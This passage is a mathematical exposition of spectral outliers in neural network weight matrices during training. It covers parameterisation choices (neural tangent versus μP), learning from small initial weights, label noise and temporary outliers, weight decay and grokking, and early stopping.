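Choosing $\gamma = 1$ at every width gives the neural tangent parameterisation, in which the untrained network has outputs of order one. If $\sigma = 1$ as well and the input dimension stays at 100, the update has strength 1.41 at every width. The edge of the bulk, $\sigma(1+\sqrt{N/D})$, grows from 2 with 100 hidden units to 11 with 10,000.

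In the wider network, each entry of $u$ is about 0.01, so training changes the input to each hidden unit by roughly 1% of its initial size. The output still changes by an amount of order one, because every unit's change has the same sign as its output weight, so the 10,000 contributions, each about 1/10,000 in size, add up. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the output by only about 0.01.

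In the lazy regime, each weight matrix stays so close to its starting point that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed random features.

The threshold theorem gives an exact answer to whether this student has an outlier. Training replaces one row of the noise, the row along $u$, with $\gamma v$. When an independent signal of strength $s$ is added to noise, the squared length of that row is $s^2+\sigma^2$, so the condition $s > \sigma r^{1/4}$ becomes

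$$\gamma > \sigma\sqrt{1+\sqrt r} .$$

For $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ this fails for every shape $r$. An outlier does not appear even temporarily, because the row moves in a straight line from a random vector of length 1 to $v$ and is never longer than 1. The loss falls to zero while the singular values of $W$ stay inside the bulk.

Only the ratio $\gamma/\sigma$ enters the condition. Dividing the output by a larger constant therefore has the same effect as starting from smaller weights.

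Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, measured the lazy regime in networks with three weight matrices and rectifier activations. They trained networks of 16 to 4,096 hidden units on 200 photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, until the training loss was close to zero. Under the neural tangent parameterisation, the largest singular value of the change in the middle matrix, relative to that of the initial matrix, fell as $1/\sqrt N$, and so did the relative change in the hidden features. The BBP threshold of a square matrix is half the edge of its bulk, so an update that keeps shrinking relative to the initial matrix must eventually fall below the threshold.

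### Keeping the update in proportion to the noise

Yang and colleagues define feature learning as a change in the hidden units that does not vanish as the network gets wider. For one training example, the update $\Delta W$ is the outer product of a backward vector and the layer's input $h$, so it stretches $h$ by exactly its largest singular value. A random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs also stretches a typical vector by a fixed fraction of its largest singular value. For the hidden units to change by the same proportion at every width, the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ must therefore stay proportional to that of $W$. This requirement, which Yang and colleagues call the spectral condition, fixes up to a constant the signal-to-noise ratio that determines whether an outlier appears.

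The maximal-update parameterisation (μP) satisfies the condition. Hidden layers start at the usual scale, but the output weights start $\sqrt N$ times smaller. The output begins near zero, so the hidden weights must move further to change it. Under the neural tangent parameterisation, the gradient reaching a middle layer is $\sqrt N$ times larger than under μP, but the step size is $N$ times smaller, so the update shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Rescaling the network's output and lowering the step size to match turns one parameterisation into the other, and $\gamma$ does this in the student above.

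In the CIFAR-10 experiment, μP kept the relative change in the middle matrix and in the features roughly constant as width increased from 16 to 4,096 units. The sum of squared changes, relative to the sum of squared weights, still fell. A square random matrix has $N$ singular values of comparable size and the update has only a few, so the typical entry of the update is $\sqrt N$ times smaller than the typical initial weight, or 64 times smaller at 4,096 units. Under μP, the common claim that weights barely move in very wide networks therefore holds for individual entries but not for singular values.

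This argument depends on the updates having low rank, which is not obvious for large batches. Yang and colleagues computed gradient updates for networks with 300 hidden units and measured their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank could have been as high as 300, but it stayed below 10 even for large batches.

The table below shows how the two parameterisations affect the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W/N$ in the linear student, calculated from the threshold theorem with $\sigma = 1$. The neural tangent case uses $\gamma = 2$ at every width and μP uses $\gamma = 2\sqrt r$, so the two agree at $r = 1$.

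| Hidden units per input, $r$ | Before training | After training, neural tangent | After training, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 5.07 |
| 16 | 1.56 | 1.56 (no outlier) | 5.02 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 1.21 (no outlier) | 5.00 |

Under μP the outlier ends in almost the same place at every width, but when it appears varies more. At $r = 1$, 4 and 16, it leaves the bulk after the student has covered 69%, 41% and 26% of the distance to the target. In the neural tangent case it leaves after 69% at $r = 1$ and 86% at $r = 4$, and it never appears at $r = 16$.

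### Signals that depend on the noise

The spectral condition controls orders of magnitude. It does not determine when an outlier appears. Lauditi and colleagues derived a condition that does, and that holds even when the updates depend on the initial weights. In the notation used here, they write a layer's weights after $T$ steps as

$$W(T) = W(0) + \frac1D\sum_{t<T} g_t\,h_t^\top ,$$

where $h_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the backward signal, with the step size and the error absorbed into it. With several examples per step, the sum has one term for each.

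Their method is dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from the physics of disordered systems that replaces a huge number of interacting variables with a few self-consistent averages. Some of these averages are correlations, $h_t\cdot h_{t'}/D$ and $g_t\cdot g_{t'}/N$, which measure how similar the vectors are at different steps. The others are responses, which measure how much $h_t$ shifts after a small change to $W(0)^\top g_{t'}$, and how much $g_t$ shifts after a small change to $W(0)h_{t'}$, and are zero for a signal that does not depend on the initial noise.

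Lauditi and colleagues first solve for these averages, which describe training. They then introduce a fictitious test vector that evolves under the trained matrix, and its behaviour reveals the spectrum. For $S$ rank-one terms, the result is a matrix $A(z)$ with $4S$ rows, built from the correlations, the responses and the Marchenko–Pastur law. The outliers are the values of $z$ outside the bulk at which

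$$\det A(z) = 0 .$$

With a single term and no responses, this reduces to the classical condition $s > \sigma r^{1/4}$, where $s$ is the length of $g$ times the length of $h$, divided by $D$.

The linear student shows that the responses can change the condition for an outlier. In this example the response of $h$ is $-1$, and the determinant then gives the correct condition, $\gamma > \sigma\sqrt{1+\sqrt r}$. Treating the update, which has strength $\sqrt{\gamma^2+\sigma^2}$, as an independent signal would instead give $\sqrt{\gamma^2+\sigma^2} > \sigma r^{1/4}$. For $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, this predicts an outlier in every network with fewer than four hidden units per input, but none of these networks has one, because half of the update's squared strength goes into cancelling noise, which shortens a row of the matrix.

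### When outliers escape in wide networks

Lauditi and colleagues apply the condition in two settings. One is a nonlinear network of any depth whose width goes to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed. They scale the output by $1/(\gamma_0 N)$ and call $\gamma_0$ the richness. As $\gamma_0$ goes to zero, the network becomes lazy and the updates to its hidden matrices vanish. Larger values of $\gamma_0$ push the outliers further out.

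They tested the theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers and $\sigma = 1$. It learned the target $z + z^2/2$, where $z$ is the input's component along one direction in ten dimensions. The predicted largest eigenvalues of the hidden weights matched the measured ones throughout training. In a network with two hidden layers trained on random minibatches, the largest eigenvalue followed an irregular path, which the condition also predicted.

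Solving the exact equations takes too much computation for most realistic tasks, since the computation grows with the cube of the number of update terms. Lauditi and colleagues therefore tested the theory only qualitatively for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, with 256 to 2,048 channels under μP. After thousands of steps, the bulk of a convolutional layer's spectrum had not moved, and a few outliers had left it. The outliers moved almost identically at all widths.

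The other setting is a deep linear network in which the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. Width affects the loss here, so one can ask whether networks of different widths train alike. The bulk again stays fixed, and the number of outliers equals the number of outputs. When the first outlier appears and how it then grows depend little on width under μP, but strongly under the neural tangent parameterisation, where wide networks approach the lazy limit.

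The neural tangent kernel measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output for another, and its largest eigenvalue limits how large a step can be before training becomes unstable. For a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, the matrix behind the kernel is $W^\top W/N$ plus a multiple of the identity, so an outlier in the first-layer weights sets the kernel's top eigenvalue. This eigenvalue grows after the transition until training reaches the edge of stability, where the step is only just small enough to keep training stable. Because μP puts the outlier in nearly the same place at every width, the largest stable step is nearly the same too. Engineers use μP because this lets them tune the step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

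### Tasks with many outputs

The separation into a fixed bulk and a few outliers fails when the number of outputs is comparable to the width. Lauditi and colleagues trained a residual network on ImageNet, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10, and found that the whole bulk of an early layer shifted left while a tail grew beyond its right edge. The effect was stronger in small language models trained on four billion tokens of web text. These models had 3 to 24 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, so even the widest had only 1,536 dimensions, compared with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries.

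A linear network with $C$ outputs shows why. After one gradient step, the update is the product of the random output weights and the target matrix, and its rank is as large as the smallest of $C$, $N$ and $D$. In a very wide network, all eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ start at 1, for $\sigma = 1$. The step moves the top of the spectrum to

$$1 + \gamma_0^2\left(1+\sqrt{D/C}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\gamma_0$ now includes the step size. With $\gamma_0 = 1$ and as many outputs as inputs, this is 5. If $C$ is smaller than $D$, the other $D - C$ eigenvalues stay at 1, as in the two-band spectrum that Forner and colleagues found for many signals. If $C$ is $D$ or more, every eigenvalue can move, and no untouched bulk remains against which to define an outlier.

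The edge of the spectrum still settles down as the network widens. At finite $r$ it is higher by a fraction of roughly $r_*/r$, with

$$r_* = \sqrt{C/D} + \frac{C/D}{\gamma_0^2\left(1+\sqrt{C/D}\right)} .$$

For $C = D$ and $\gamma_0 = 1$, $r_*$ is 1.5, so 15 hidden units per input bring the edge to within about 10% of its limit. The calculation explains how a bulk can deform, but it covers a single step and does not predict the spectrum of a trained language model. Lauditi and colleagues leave longer training to future work.

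### Small weights: the noise is also the seed

With very small initial weights, the random start both hides the signal and provides the values from which it grows. Suppose a two-layer linear network computes $W_2W_1x$ and is trained to match a target $s\,uv^\top$. Let $a = W_1v$ be the hidden activity that the input direction $v$ produces, and let $b = W_2^\top u$ be the weights from the hidden units to the output direction $u$. The network's strength along the target is $p = a\cdot b$. If both layers start at zero, neither receives a gradient, so the signal can only grow from the random values of $a$ and $b$.

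Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case in which $a$ and $b$ are parallel. Their lengths, also written $a$ and $b$, then obey

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = a\,(s-ab),$$

with $\tau = \eta t$ as before. Each layer grows at a rate proportional to the other. Multiplying the equations by $a$ and $b$ shows that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. If the lengths start equal they stay equal, and

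$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = 2p\,(s-p), \qquad p(\tau) = \frac{s\,e^{2s\tau}}{e^{2s\tau}-1+s/p_0}.$$

While $p$ is small it grows exponentially at rate $2s$, and then it levels off at $s$. The loss along this direction is $\tfrac12(s-p)^2$, so it stays flat, drops steeply and flattens again. The network has learned half of the target at

$$\tau_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{p_0}-1\right).$$

Since $p_0$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$, every tenfold reduction in the initial scale adds $\ln(10)/s$, or about $2.3/s$, to the time it takes to learn a direction of strength $s$. Stronger directions are learned first. With $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, a direction of strength 3 is half learned at $\tau = 2.5$ and one of strength 1 at $\tau = 6.9$. With many directions of different strengths, the separate drops in the loss can blur into a smooth decline.

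Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 inputs, each paired with a 1,000-dimensional output generated from a tree of nested categories. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, and tanh networks followed them reasonably well. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement for tanh networks probably depends on the problem. Researchers still use linear networks to study the effect of depth, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds an analysis of rectifier networks from linear modules.

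### The outlier and the drop in the loss

Random initial weights do not make $a$ and $b$ parallel, but training does. While $p$ is much smaller than $s$, the equations become $da/d\tau = s\,b$ and $db/d\tau = s\,a$ for the full vectors, so

$$a(\tau) = a_0\cosh(s\tau) + b_0\sinh(s\tau).$$

The sum $a + b$ grows exponentially and the difference shrinks. If both layers are square with scale $\sigma$, then $a_0$ and $b_0$ are unrelated vectors of length $\sigma$. At later times the result matches the Saxe formula started from $p_0 = \sigma^2/2$.

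The threshold theorem then says when the first layer acquires an outlier. In this early phase training changes only $W_1v$, and its new value is independent of everything else in $W_1$. An outlier appears when the squared length of $W_1v$ exceeds $\sigma^2(r+\sqrt r)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ for a square layer. The squared length is $\sigma^2\cosh(2s\tau)$, so the condition is $\cosh(2s\tau) > 2$, or

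$$\tau > \frac{0.66}{s}.$$

The initial scale cancels out because smaller weights make the bulk narrower and the seed weaker by the same factor. The table compares this network with the one-layer model for a square matrix and $s = 1$, and gives all times as values of $\eta t$.

| Initial scale $\sigma$ | One layer: outlier appears | One layer: half learned | Two layers: outlier appears | Two layers: half learned |
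|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 7.3 |

When the outlier appears in the two-layer network with $\sigma = 0.01$, the loss is still 99.97% of its initial value. By $\tau = 2$ the top right singular vector of $W_1$ has a squared overlap of 0.96 with $v$, and the loss has still hardly changed. A plot of the singular values would show the signal well before a plot of the loss would.

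In a three-layer network where each layer has strength $a$ along the target, $da/d\tau = a^2(s-a^3)$ and the wait is about $1/(s\,a_0)$, so reducing the initial weights tenfold makes the wait ten times longer. The outlier also appears later by about the same factor, because each layer's gradient passes through two small matrices while the bulk shrinks by only one factor of $\sigma$. The time at which the outlier appears is therefore independent of the initial scale only for two layers.

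### When the random part has to decay first

At larger initial scales, the network must also remove its random output, and this slows the growth of the signal. The simplest example is a student $xy^\top$ made of two vectors, which learns the target $s\,uv^\top$. The gradient gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = s\,(v\cdot y)\,u - |y|^2x, \qquad \frac{dy}{d\tau} = s\,(u\cdot x)\,v - |x|^2y .$$

The last term in each equation shrinks the whole vector. The first term pushes $x$ towards $u$ in proportion to how much of $y$ already lies along $v$, which is very little in high dimensions. So the irrelevant components decay while the correct ones grow slowly.

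If both vectors start with length $\rho$, the strength of the student's output falls as $\rho^2/(1+2\rho^2\tau)$. The sum of the two correct components, $u\cdot x + v\cdot y$, is multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{s\tau}}{\sqrt{1+2\rho^2\tau}}$$

until the student begins to fit the target. For $\rho^2 > s$ this factor is below one at first, so the seed itself shrinks before it grows.

With $s = \rho = 1$ and 100 dimensions, the loss starts near 1 and falls to about 0.54 by $\tau = 1$, almost entirely because the random output is disappearing. It then stays near 0.5, the loss of a student that outputs zero, until the correct components become dominant and it drops again. The random part delays this second drop by about one unit of $\tau$. A student with many hidden units has a shorter plateau because it has many such pairs of vectors, and their seeds add up.

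The early fall in this loss curve is the same noise removal that dominated the one-layer model.

### Neurons as power iterations

In nonlinear networks, small initial weights also turn the early phase into a linear problem. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, assume that each layer starts much smaller than the one before it and that the layers train one at a time, from the input upwards. The network's output is then close to zero, so the error is close to the label $y$. Expanding the activation function for small inputs gives the following approximation for a single hidden unit with weights $w$:

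$$w(t) \approx e^{c\,\hat C t}\,w(0), \qquad \hat C = \frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu\, z_\mu z_\mu^\top .$$

Here $z_\mu$ is the layer's input for example $\mu$, and $c$ is a constant whose sign varies from unit to unit. The weights also drift along the average of $y_\mu z_\mu$, the direction that a single large step finds. The exponential is a form of power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly applying the matrix to a random vector. All units in the layer share $\hat C$ but start from different random seeds.

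The equation is linear in $w$, so the size of the initial weights does not affect how fast a unit turns towards the top eigenvectors. Small weights matter because they keep the network in this linear phase long enough for the turn to finish. The final direction depends on $\hat C$, which the data determine. With too few examples, the largest eigenvalues of $\hat C$ come from sampling noise, and the units align just as quickly with a meaningless direction.

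Dandi and colleagues describe the change from noise to signal in $\hat C$ as a BBP-type transition in the number of examples. A feature emerges when its average correlation with the labels exceeds the sampling fluctuations among the directions that compete with it. They estimate the number of competing directions from the data's spectrum, so their criterion predicts only the order of magnitude of the required sample size.

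They then replaced gradient descent with the filter. At each layer, their algorithm computes the top eigenvectors of $\hat C$, projects the data onto them and passes the result through a random nonlinear layer, without backpropagation. They tested it on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. With few training examples, the algorithm matched or beat the early stages of gradient descent. In a network with four hidden layers trained one at a time, each layer's top singular directions moved towards the predicted ones while that layer was training. With 200 examples, the leading eigenvalues of $\hat C$ lay inside the bulk, and several separated from it as the number of examples grew towards 50,000.

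This is evidence that training from small initial weights follows the spectrum of a label-weighted data matrix. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where all layers learn at once and start at similar scales.

### Threshold or exponential growth

In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, the signal grows exponentially from a small random overlap, and the loss drops once the signal is large enough. The signal also rises above the noise in the weights, which is another possible explanation for when learning starts in the small-weight regime, but in this network it does not set the time of the drop.

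The easiest way to test whether the drop in loss depends on the outlier's appearance is to change the initial scale $\sigma$. In the two-layer network, reducing $\sigma$ tenfold should delay the drop by $2.3/s$ without changing when the outlier appears. If the drop depended on the outlier, the two times would shift together. The network's strength along the target, plotted on a logarithmic scale, should also soon become a straight line of slope $2s$, with no bend when the outlier appears at $\tau = 0.66/s$.

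A more direct test changes the noise without changing the seed. In a teacher–student experiment one knows $v$, so one can multiply the initial $W_1$ by three in every input direction except $v$. The bulk becomes three times wider, so the outlier appears at time $1.8/s$ instead of $0.66/s$. The vectors $a$ and $b$ start from the same values, so if $\sigma$ is 0.01 the loss should drop at nearly the same time. If the drop moved with the outlier, the threshold would be controlling learning. The test is easiest to interpret in a linear network, because with an activation function the extra noise also changes how strongly each hidden unit responds to $v$.

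## Limited or uneven data: signals that appear and then vanish

With unlimited data and step sizes below one, the bulk of the one-layer linear model only shrinks, because the gradient adds no randomness. Real training sets are finite and their labels contain errors. The student fits these errors along with the teacher, which adds a second random matrix to the weights. This matrix starts at zero and grows during training, so the bulk can shrink and then widen again, covering a signal that had been visible.

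### Two kinds of noise in the weights

Coeurdoux and colleagues solved a model in which this happens. The student is a square linear layer with $N$ inputs and $N$ outputs. The training set has $M = \alpha N$ examples, which form the columns of a matrix $X$, and the labels are

$$Y = s^*vv^\top X + Z ,$$

where $s^*$ is the strength of the teacher and the entries of $Z$ are independent Gaussian errors of variance $1/M$. Training follows gradient flow on $\tfrac12\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2$. With $C = XX^\top$, the weights obey $dW/d\tau = YX^\top - WC$. Solving this and inserting the labels gives

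$$W(\tau) = W(0)\,e^{-\tau C} + ZX^\top C^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\tau C}\big) + s^*vv^\top\big(I-e^{-\tau C}\big).$$

The first term is the initial noise, the second is the fitted label noise, and the third is the part of the teacher that the student has learned so far.

All three depend on the eigenvalues of $C$, which measure how much the inputs vary along each direction. Along a direction with eigenvalue $c$, training multiplies the initial noise by $a = e^{-c\tau}$, the student learns a fraction $f = 1-e^{-c\tau}$ of the teacher, and the label noise has size $b = f/\sqrt c$. Once the student has fit a direction with small $c$, the label noise is large because inputs that hardly vary along that direction need a large weight to reproduce an error in the label.

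Coeurdoux and colleagues gave $C$ only two eigenvalues. In their main example, half of the directions are fast, with $c = 1$, and half are slow, with $c = 0.01$. The student has learned 95% of the teacher by $\tau = 3$ along the fast directions and by $\tau = 300$ along the slow ones. By the end of training, the label noise is ten times larger along the slow directions, while the teacher is no stronger there.

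### Where the bulk ends

The spectrum of $W$ itself is hard to follow over time, so Coeurdoux and colleagues studied the symmetric matrix $S = W + W^\top$. Without a teacher, its entries are random with mean zero and variance $V_{ij}/N$, where

$$V_{ij} = (a_i+a_j)^2 + \frac{b_i^2+b_j^2}{\alpha}.$$

With two kinds of direction, fast and slow, $V$ takes only three values: $V_{ff}$ for a pair of fast directions, $V_{ss}$ for a pair of slow ones, and $V_{fs}$ for one of each.

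No simple formula like the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the bulk of such a matrix. But the averages $g_f$ and $g_s$ of the diagonal entries of $(z-S)^{-1}$ over the fast and the slow directions satisfy two coupled equations:

$$\frac1{g_f} = z - \tfrac12V_{ff}\,g_f - \tfrac12V_{fs}\,g_s, \qquad \frac1{g_s} = z - \tfrac12V_{fs}\,g_f - \tfrac12V_{ss}\,g_s .$$

This is the 2×2 Dyson equation. A computer solves it by repeated substitution, and the solution gives the density of eigenvalues and the point where the bulk ends at any training time. Coeurdoux and colleagues compared the predicted density with 20 simulated runs at $N = 500$ and $\alpha = 1$, and the two agreed well at times from 0.1 to 2,000.

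### The critical signal strength

The teacher adds $s^*(vw^\top + wv^\top)$ to $S$, where $w = (I-e^{-\tau C})\,v$ is the part of $v$ that the student has learned. The determinant identity from the static case again reduces the search for an outlier to a 2×2 problem:

$$(1-s^*\psi)^2 = s^{*2}\,\phi\,\chi .$$

Here $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\chi$ are the products $v^\top Rv$, $v^\top Rw$ and $w^\top Rw$, with $R = (z-S)^{-1}$ taken without the teacher. In the static condition the cross term vanished, but here $v$ and $w$ point in similar directions, so $\psi$ matters. In a large matrix all three are averages of the two Dyson solutions. For example, $\psi = \tfrac12(f_f\,g_f + f_s\,g_s)$, where $f_f$ and $f_s$ are the learned fractions. The weakest visible teacher at time $\tau$ has strength

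$$s_c(\tau) = \frac{1}{\psi+\sqrt{\phi\chi}},$$

evaluated at the upper edge of the bulk.

If every direction has $c = 1$, this simplifies to

$$s_c^2 = \frac{1}{(e^\tau-1)^2} + \frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

The first term comes from the initial noise and is the condition in the unlimited-data model. The label noise sets the second term, which is a floor. Since $s_c$ only falls, a teacher stays visible once it has become visible.

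Uneven inputs change this. The table solves the equations above for $\alpha = 1$.

| Time $\tau$ | Learned, fast directions | Learned, slow directions | Upper edge of the bulk | $s_c$, half fast and half slow | $s_c$, all fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 3.4 | 1.69 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 100% | 18% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
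| 100 | 100% | 63% | 14.5 | 5.4 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 21.7 | 6.5 | 0.71 |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 22.8 | 6.6 | 0.71 |

Up to about $\tau = 5$, the student learns the fast half of the teacher and loses the initial noise along the fast directions, so $s_c$ falls. After that, the student has only the slow half left to learn. The label noise along the slow directions grows much faster than the signal, the bulk becomes almost seven times wider, and $s_c$ rises again.

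In this example, a teacher weaker than 1.69 never produces an outlier, and one stronger than about 6.6 produces an outlier that stays. Between these values, the outlier appears and later vanishes. For $s^* = 3$, it appears at about $\tau = 0.9$ and vanishes at about $\tau = 29$. In the simulations of Coeurdoux and colleagues, the outlier also appeared and then vanished for a teacher of strength 6.

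These are conjectured to be the only possible patterns. A proof would have to show that $s_c(\tau)$ either falls throughout or has a single dip, but its formula is too complicated for that. Coeurdoux and colleagues proved only that $s_c$ falls throughout when the two speeds are nearly equal. For other cases, they scanned a grid of signal strengths and input variances and counted how often the outlier appeared or vanished between $\tau = 0.05$ and $\tau = 3{,}000$. They found a temporary outlier only when the inputs were sufficiently uneven.

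### More realistic inputs and fewer examples

With two eigenvalues, the dynamics have only two speeds, and a sharp window might depend on that. Coeurdoux and colleagues drew the singular values of $X$ from a power-law density with exponent $-1.5$ between 0.1 and 5, and ran 30 simulations with $N = 400$. The overlap with a teacher of strength 10 rose and stayed high. At strengths 2 and 3 it rose, peaked and fell back to chance level, and at about 1 or below it never left chance level. They also saw a temporary outlier in a small tanh network. So the window can appear without two separate speeds, though testing one power law reveals little about how the window's length depends on the spread of the inputs.

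The threshold rises steeply with fewer examples. With slow directions at $c = 0.01$, the weakest teacher that ever becomes visible has strength 1.69 at one example per dimension and about 41 at one example per hundred dimensions. At a fixed teacher strength, the window in which the signal is visible narrows as $\alpha$ falls and eventually closes. A smaller training set increases the fitted label noise and leaves most input directions without any data.

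### Directions with no data

When $\alpha$ is below one, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the input directions is orthogonal to every example. The gradient has no component along these directions, so the initial weights there never change. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, called them the frozen subspace. These directions weaken the outlier because their initial weights add permanent noise to the bulk and because the student learns none of the teacher along them.

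Large initial weights also hurt predictions when data are limited. For a student with one output and almost noiseless labels, Advani and Saxe found that the remaining test error is proportional to $1-\alpha$ times the sum of the variances of the teacher's weights and the initial weights. Starting with weights as large as the teacher's therefore doubles this error compared with starting at zero. With plenty of data, the initial weights stop mattering.

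Weight decay removes the frozen noise, but slowly. It adds a penalty $\tfrac12\kappa\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss, so each step multiplies the weights along a direction without data by $1-\eta\kappa$. The noise halves after

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\kappa}$$

steps. This is a calculation from the update rule. For $\eta\kappa = 0.0001$ it gives about 6,900 steps, and shrinking the noise to 1% takes about 46,000. Momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to each new one, can shorten the wait. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the exact rate for linear models and found that momentum with coefficient $\beta$ divides the time by roughly $1/(1-\beta)$, provided the penalty is part of the gradient. With $\beta = 0.9$ the noise halves in about 690 steps. If the optimiser applies the decay separately from the momentum, the figure remains 6,900.

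Kim proposes this slow decay as an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but does well on new inputs only much later. In directions that are absent from the training set but present in new inputs, noise left over from initialisation spoils predictions until weight decay removes it. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that a smaller decay lengthens the delay in a regularised linear regression. Experiments give times of a similar order. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), ten runs with a step size of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, again a product of 0.0001, began to generalise after 12,700 steps on average. With a decay of 1.0 it took 2,100 steps, and with 0.01 none of the ten runs began to generalise.

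Weight decay, like early stopping, limits the label noise along slow directions. At the end of training with weight decay, the label noise along a direction has size $\sqrt c/(c+\kappa)$ instead of $1/\sqrt c$. In the example with fast and slow directions, $\kappa = 0.1$ reduces it from 10 to 0.91 along the slow directions. The condition for $s_c$ then gives a threshold of 1.12 at the end of training. Without weight decay, the threshold is 6.6 at the end of training and 1.69 at the best stopping time. With weight decay, a teacher of strength 3 would therefore stay visible however long training continues.

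### A window in the step size

Limited data can also make an outlier come and go as the step size increases, even when the labels contain no errors. Park, Bocchi and colleagues analysed a single step of their linear model on $\alpha D$ Gaussian examples:

$$W' = W\big(I-\eta\hat C\big) + \eta\,uv^\top\hat C .$$

With finite data, the eigenvalues $x$ of the sample covariance $\hat C$ spread from $(1-1/\sqrt\alpha)^2$ to $(1+1/\sqrt\alpha)^2$. The step multiplies the noise along each eigenvector by $1-\eta x$, so no step size cancels all of the noise, whereas one does with unlimited data. The average squared factor is $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2/\alpha$, and its minimum over $\eta$ is $1/(1+\alpha)$. The best single step therefore leaves half of the noise variance at one example per dimension and 9% at ten.

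Too large a step therefore amplifies the noise along directions with large $x$, which can hide the signal again. Park, Bocchi and colleagues derived the outlier condition by averaging over the Marchenko–Pastur law of $\hat C$, and checked it on matrices with 12,800 rows for $\alpha = 1$, 3 and 10. At $\alpha = 1$ the outlier existed only in a narrow range of step sizes, and as $\alpha$ grew the curves approached the unlimited-data result. Solving their condition for $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ gives the step-size ranges below. The last column is the step size above which repeated steps diverge.

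| Examples per dimension $\alpha$ | Outlier appears at $\eta$ | Outlier vanishes at $\eta$ | Repeated steps diverge above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 | about 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.54 | above 100 | 1.15 |
| unlimited | 0.46 | never | 2 |

With one example per dimension ($\alpha = 1$), any step large enough to produce an outlier immediately is too large to repeat stably. With 3 or 10 examples per dimension, the outlier vanishes only at a step size more than three times the largest stable one. When steps are small enough to repeat stably and the labels have no errors, the noise decreases in every direction that has data. This window of step sizes therefore applies to a single large step, and would not by itself make an outlier vanish during ordinary training.

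### Early stopping and test error

Practitioners often stop training when the error on held-out data starts to rise. Coeurdoux and colleagues propose the temporary outlier as a mechanism for this early stopping. They define the best stopping time as the time when the top eigenvector of $S$ has its largest squared overlap with $v$. The overlap is zero at both ends of the window, so the best time lies inside it.

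Their definition concerns how well someone could read the teacher off the weights, and they leave the link to test error for future work. A direct calculation in their model suggests that the two can disagree. Suppose new inputs have the same variances as the training inputs. A wrong weight along a direction then costs $c$ times its square, so the noise along a fast direction contributes

$$e^{-2\tau} + \frac{(1-e^{-\tau})^2}{\alpha}$$

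to the test error. At $\alpha = 1$ this is smallest when the student has learned half of everything, at $\tau = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The slow directions hardly change before then. For $N = 500$ and a teacher of strength 3, the teacher's own contribution moves the minimum only to 0.70, before the outlier appears at about 0.9. A teacher of strength 2 becomes visible at about $\tau = 2$, when the test error has been rising for some time.

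Even at the best stopping time, noise contributes about 127 to the test error, while a student that always outputs zero has an error of about 4.5. Each of the 500 outputs fits its own label errors, and the teacher is only a single direction among them, so early stopping alone does not make the full matrix predict well.

Early stopping can also work where no outlier is possible. Advani and Saxe's student has a single output, so its weight matrix is one row, with one singular value and no bulk. Its test error still falls and then rises, because label noise along directions with small $c$ takes longest to fit and adds the most error. Stopping at the best time gave a test error that differed by less than 3% from that of the best possible penalty on the squared weights, which no other method can beat in their setting. The test error rose most at $\alpha = 1$, where $C$ has many eigenvalues close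 to zero.

In deeper networks that start from small weights, the threshold is more closely connected to test error. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, trained two-layer linear students on noisy labels from a low-rank teacher, using inputs of equal variance. The input-label correlation matrix is then the teacher plus noise, so the static threshold theorem applies to the data before training starts. A student with small initial weights learns the strongest singular directions of this matrix first. It therefore learns a teacher above the threshold before the noise, and starts to overfit when it reaches the bulk of noise singular values.

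For a rank-one teacher whose outlier is well clear of the bulk, the lowest test error, as a fraction of the error of a student that outputs zero, is

$$1 - q^2q_v^2 ,$$

where $q^2$ and $q_v^2$ are the left and right overlaps of the static theorem. With $r = 0.5$ and label noise of scale 1, this gives 0.54 for a teacher of strength 1.5 and 0.16 for one of strength 3. Below $r^{1/4} = 0.84$ the student does no better than outputting zero at any time.

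The good period also lasts longer when the gap is larger. If the student starts with strength 0.001 along every direction, the formula of Saxe and colleagues gives half-learned times of $\tau = 1.24$ for a strength-3 teacher and 2.18 for the largest noise direction. For a teacher of strength 1, just above the threshold, the times are 2.15 and 2.18, so the student learns the signal and the noise almost together.

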